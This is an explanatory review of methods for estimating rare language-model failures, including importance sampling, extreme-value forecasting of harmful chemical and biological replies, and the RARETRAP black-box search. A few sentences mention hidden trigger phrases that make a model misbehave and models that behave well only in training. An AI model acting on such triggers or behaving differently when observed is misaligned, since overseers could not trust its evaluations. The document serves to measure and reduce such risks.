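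Suppose a model fails exactly when three features are all present, and each occurs independently in 1% of inputs. The failure rate is one in a million. The investigator draws 1,000 inputs in which each feature independently has a 50% chance of appearing, and sees about 125 failures. Each failure has the weight (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million, so the estimate is 125 × 0.000008 / 1,000, which is one in a million. The standard error is about 8% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 143 million inputs to be as precise.

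The estimate is unreliable if the new distribution rarely or never produces inputs that fail for another reason. Suppose the model also fails whenever a fourth feature is present, which occurs in one input in 100,000. The true rate is then 11 in a million. If the new distribution never produces the fourth feature, the estimate stays at one in a million however many inputs the investigator draws. If it produces the feature at its natural frequency, the estimate is correct on average, but 99 runs in 100 will contain no example and produce the same low estimate. Occasionally a run will include an input with the fourth feature and none of the others. Its weight is almost 8, which raises the estimate to about 0.8%, some 700 times too high. The standard error doesn't reveal the problem in a typical run, because all the failures have the same weight and the error looks small.

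Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They point out that a search for failures can make it worse by concentrating on the few routes that are easiest to find. A common safeguard is to draw some inputs from the original distribution. If half the inputs come from it, no weight can exceed 2, but the fourth feature remains just as unlikely to appear.

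### A black-box version for arithmetic problems

Importance sampling can work with the model's replies alone if the inputs have a simple structure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses school arithmetic problems with blanks for names and numbers, and starts by filling the blanks uniformly at random. It then keeps the problems the model gets wrong, makes the values in them more likely, and repeats. The weights are easy to calculate because the investigator knows the probability of every value.

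The method worked well because the errors were highly concentrated. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b (an open OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort) occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In the best case, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on another template, the method needed 1/156 as many model runs as uniform sampling to reach the same precision.

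The search changes the distribution only when a batch contains a failure, so it can't begin until it finds one. The study reports results only where failures were common enough to check, mostly at rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Chat conversations also have no list of blanks with known probabilities.

### Random text with exact probabilities

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated much lower probabilities by using random text. Their employer, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), hopes to use such estimates to reduce the worst behaviour of AI systems. They defined eight input distributions with independent tokens. One produces hexadecimal characters, another produces capital letters and punctuation after "He screamed:", and another produces English words drawn by frequency, such as "School not found from cm an in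 one to shooting everyone".

Nobody sends such inputs, but the probability of each one is exactly the product of its tokens' probabilities, so p(x)/q(x) is easy to compute. We have no such formula for the probability that a user will paste in a particular email and ask for a shorter version.

Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability that a model's most likely next token is a particular target token. They used small transformers with one, two and four layers, and ran each on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to measure the probabilities directly. They then chose 256 targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 model calls. The direct measurements are themselves noisy at the bottom of this range, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion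 samples.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) calculates how much each token at each position would raise the target's score on average, then makes the tokens that raise it more likely. Because this is a first-order method, it misses interactions between tokens, such as a score that is high only when the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score.

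The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary random samples and don't need to find an input that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to calculate how often the target should have the highest score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each list of activations from just before the output into two uncorrelated parts. It combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples would yield about 4.3 billion combinations, and counts how many would produce the target. The estimate is right only if the two parts are also independent.

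Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing one constant for every target. ITGIS did best on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models depending more on interactions between tokens.

This ranking depends on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. The methods often returned zero, which would have made the penalty infinite, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known true probabilities, which an investigator with a real model would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test without the adjustment. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets, while QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest targets.

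Parulekar and Liu also tested their own method, which searches the activations in stages. It matched or beat QLD when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, but QLD did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, as they are under Wu and Hilton's penalty. If the true value is r times the estimate, that penalty is r − ln r − 1, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

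None of Wu and Hilton's methods works with a strict black box. The importance sampling methods need gradients, QLD needs activations, and the bell curve method needs the scores of all tokens. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* argues for using internals with the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that yields a particular output is practically impossible, so importance sampling would return zero. Someone who knew how the function worked could treat its output as random and calculate the probability of that output immediately.

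### Rare replies to one prompt

A chat model's random choice of words can also produce a rare failure on an ordinary prompt. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by sampling replies from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then weighting each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes the copy by steering the model towards harmful replies. Yang and colleagues instead adjust the copy's weights. After training the copy, they needed only 128 samples per estimate for events in GPT-2 Small with probabilities below one in ten million. Typically, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

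*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but uses its internal representations to decide which partly written replies get more of the sampling budget. All three methods therefore need access to more than the model's replies. They also leave open which prompts to study, and risk can vary enormously between prompts.

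### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses this variation between prompts to forecast rare behaviours. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one reply shows the behaviour. Even if a thousand queries produce no bad reply, their elicitation probabilities can differ measurably, and the highest ones indicate what to expect from a larger number of queries.

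The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. It assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. The investigator fits a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extends it to higher scores.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and on the assumed line it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. An ordinary test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would probably have found nothing.

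The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose upper tail falls exponentially and so is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They chose it by analogy with the regular improvement of language models during training, and they suggest testing the fit for each forecast.

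In the main experiments, a version of Claude wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They report that 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, and 86% did when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error across the main settings was still about 50-fold, so some misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of about 250-fold. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

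These experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, so the same information in other words did not count. Measuring this takes a single pass through the model but requires access to token probabilities. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and checked each for a telling keyword, which requires only the replies. The average error for the riskiest query was about 1.5-fold, but the elicitation probabilities were much higher than in the other experiments and so easier to measure.

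Small risks also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 queries from samples of 1,000, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

In all these tests, "deployment" meant more queries from the same generator. The method assumes that test queries and real queries have the same distribution, and the researchers did not study what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. They suggest drawing the test set from past usage, which would combine their extrapolation with deployment simulation.

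Even with the right distribution, the method, like importance sampling, can miss a separate cause of the failure. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model misbehave. A sample of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of including the phrase, and the ten riskiest queries in a sample without it give no information about its effect. The straight line describes how a risk already visible in the sample grows, so it predicts failures from hidden triggers poorly.

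### RARETRAP

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that estimates the probability of rare events from prompts and replies alone. The method uses a second model, called the surrogate, to help construct an artificial distribution of inputs, so it does not need to define realistic ones.

RARETRAP draws 200 independent Gaussian numbers and uses a fixed calculation to turn them into 40 points in the surrogate's token embedding space. These points have roughly the same centre and spread as the embeddings of real tokens. RARETRAP then replaces each point with the nearest token and joins the 40 tokens into a prompt. Nothing ensures that the tokens make sense together.

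The 200 numbers can be changed gradually, unlike a sentence, and altering them by 1% will usually change few of the tokens. RARETRAP uses such small steps to move towards severe behaviour, so it needs a score for severity. The study mainly uses reply length as this score, and counts replies of 20,000 tokens or more as failures because they waste computing time. For the open models, it also measures repetition.

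The search starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest replies. It makes small random changes to the numbers that generate these prompts, and accepts a new prompt only if its reply is at least as long as the shortest of the 100 replies. After 900 trials, it has a new set of 1,000 prompts and again selects the top tenth. It repeats this until enough replies reach the target length. Each completed stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1.

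With Nemotron Nano 9B, an open model from Nvidia, the longest tenth of replies in the first set had at least 637 tokens. In the second set, the longest tenth had at least 1,267. In the third, 93% reached 20,000, so the estimated probability of a reply that long was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%. The three sets took 1,000 + 900 + 900 = 2,800 evaluations.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and two frontier models. The abstract's figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" applies only to cases where the failure was so common that the search was unnecessary. For example, Phi-4-reasoning exceeded 20,000 tokens on all of its first 200 prompts. Estimating the failure rate took 1,900 evaluations for GPT-5.4 (1.3%) and 3,700 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort (0.034%). In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest replies, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, so the user would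 have received no text.

In four tests on open models, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The researchers limit their claims about accuracy to the range these tests covered. None of the behaviours with published estimates is very rare by the standards of deployment. For a behaviour with a rate of 0.034%, direct sampling with 3,700 prompts would also find about one case on average, though one case gives a very imprecise estimate.

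In principle, each further factor of ten takes only 900 more evaluations, so an event with a probability of one in ten million would take about 6,400. But this requires a severity score that rises as prompts get closer to causing the failure. Length works as such a score, but "deleted the wrong virtual machine" is either true or false, so it can't guide the search. The calculation also assumes that a prompt always gets the same reply, as it did with the open models. The frontier models' replies were partly random, so some prompts may have passed a stage by luck.

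### What an artificial probability says about real use

RARETRAP's estimates depend heavily on the surrogate, the model that defines the prompts. Nemotron Nano 9B's rate of overlong replies was 54.5% when it served as its own surrogate, but 0.93% when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. Eshra and colleagues describe the figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common a behaviour is in deployment, and recommend using the same surrogate when comparing models.

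Such comparisons also depend on the surrogate. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning gave extremely repetitive replies 1.2 times as often as Qwen3.8-27B on prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, and seven times as often on prompts from another small model. Nemotron had the higher rate in both cases, but someone choosing between the models might draw different conclusions from the two ratios.

A wide enough artificial distribution could bound the failure rate in deployment. Wu and Hilton propose a distribution that assigns some probability to every input a model might meet in deployment, partly to catch models that behave well only in training. If the distribution gives each input at least a fraction c of its probability in deployment, and the model fails on the distribution at rate r, then the failure rate in deployment is at most r/c.

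With random text, c is far too small for this to help. Drawing 20 tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 produces any particular sequence with probability about 10⁻⁹⁴. If one real message in a million is a certain 20-token sentence, c can't exceed about 10⁻⁸⁸. A failure rate of one in a billion measured on random text then places no limit on the rate in use. A high rate on artificial prompts also doesn't imply a high rate in use. Phi-4-reasoning failed on every prompt in the first batch, although Eshra and colleagues describe overlong replies as rare on ordinary prompts.

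The methods therefore offer different combinations of access and realism, and nobody has checked their published estimates against deployment.

| Study | Access needed | Inputs | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Gradients, activations or all token scores | Independent random tokens | 4.3 billion inputs of the same kind |
| Jones and colleagues | Token probabilities, or many replies per query | Queries and instructions written by Claude | Larger sets of the same kind |
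| Eshra and colleagues | Replies only | Token strings built from random numbers | Direct sampling on open models |

Jones and colleagues' method is the easiest to apply to real use, because it can start from recorded conversations and needs no formula for their probabilities. A developer could compare the method's forecasts with what happens after a release, as OpenAI did with its replays. Detecting very rare failures would be a serious obstacle. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would appear about once in a sample of that size, but a grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000 would add about 100 false alarms.
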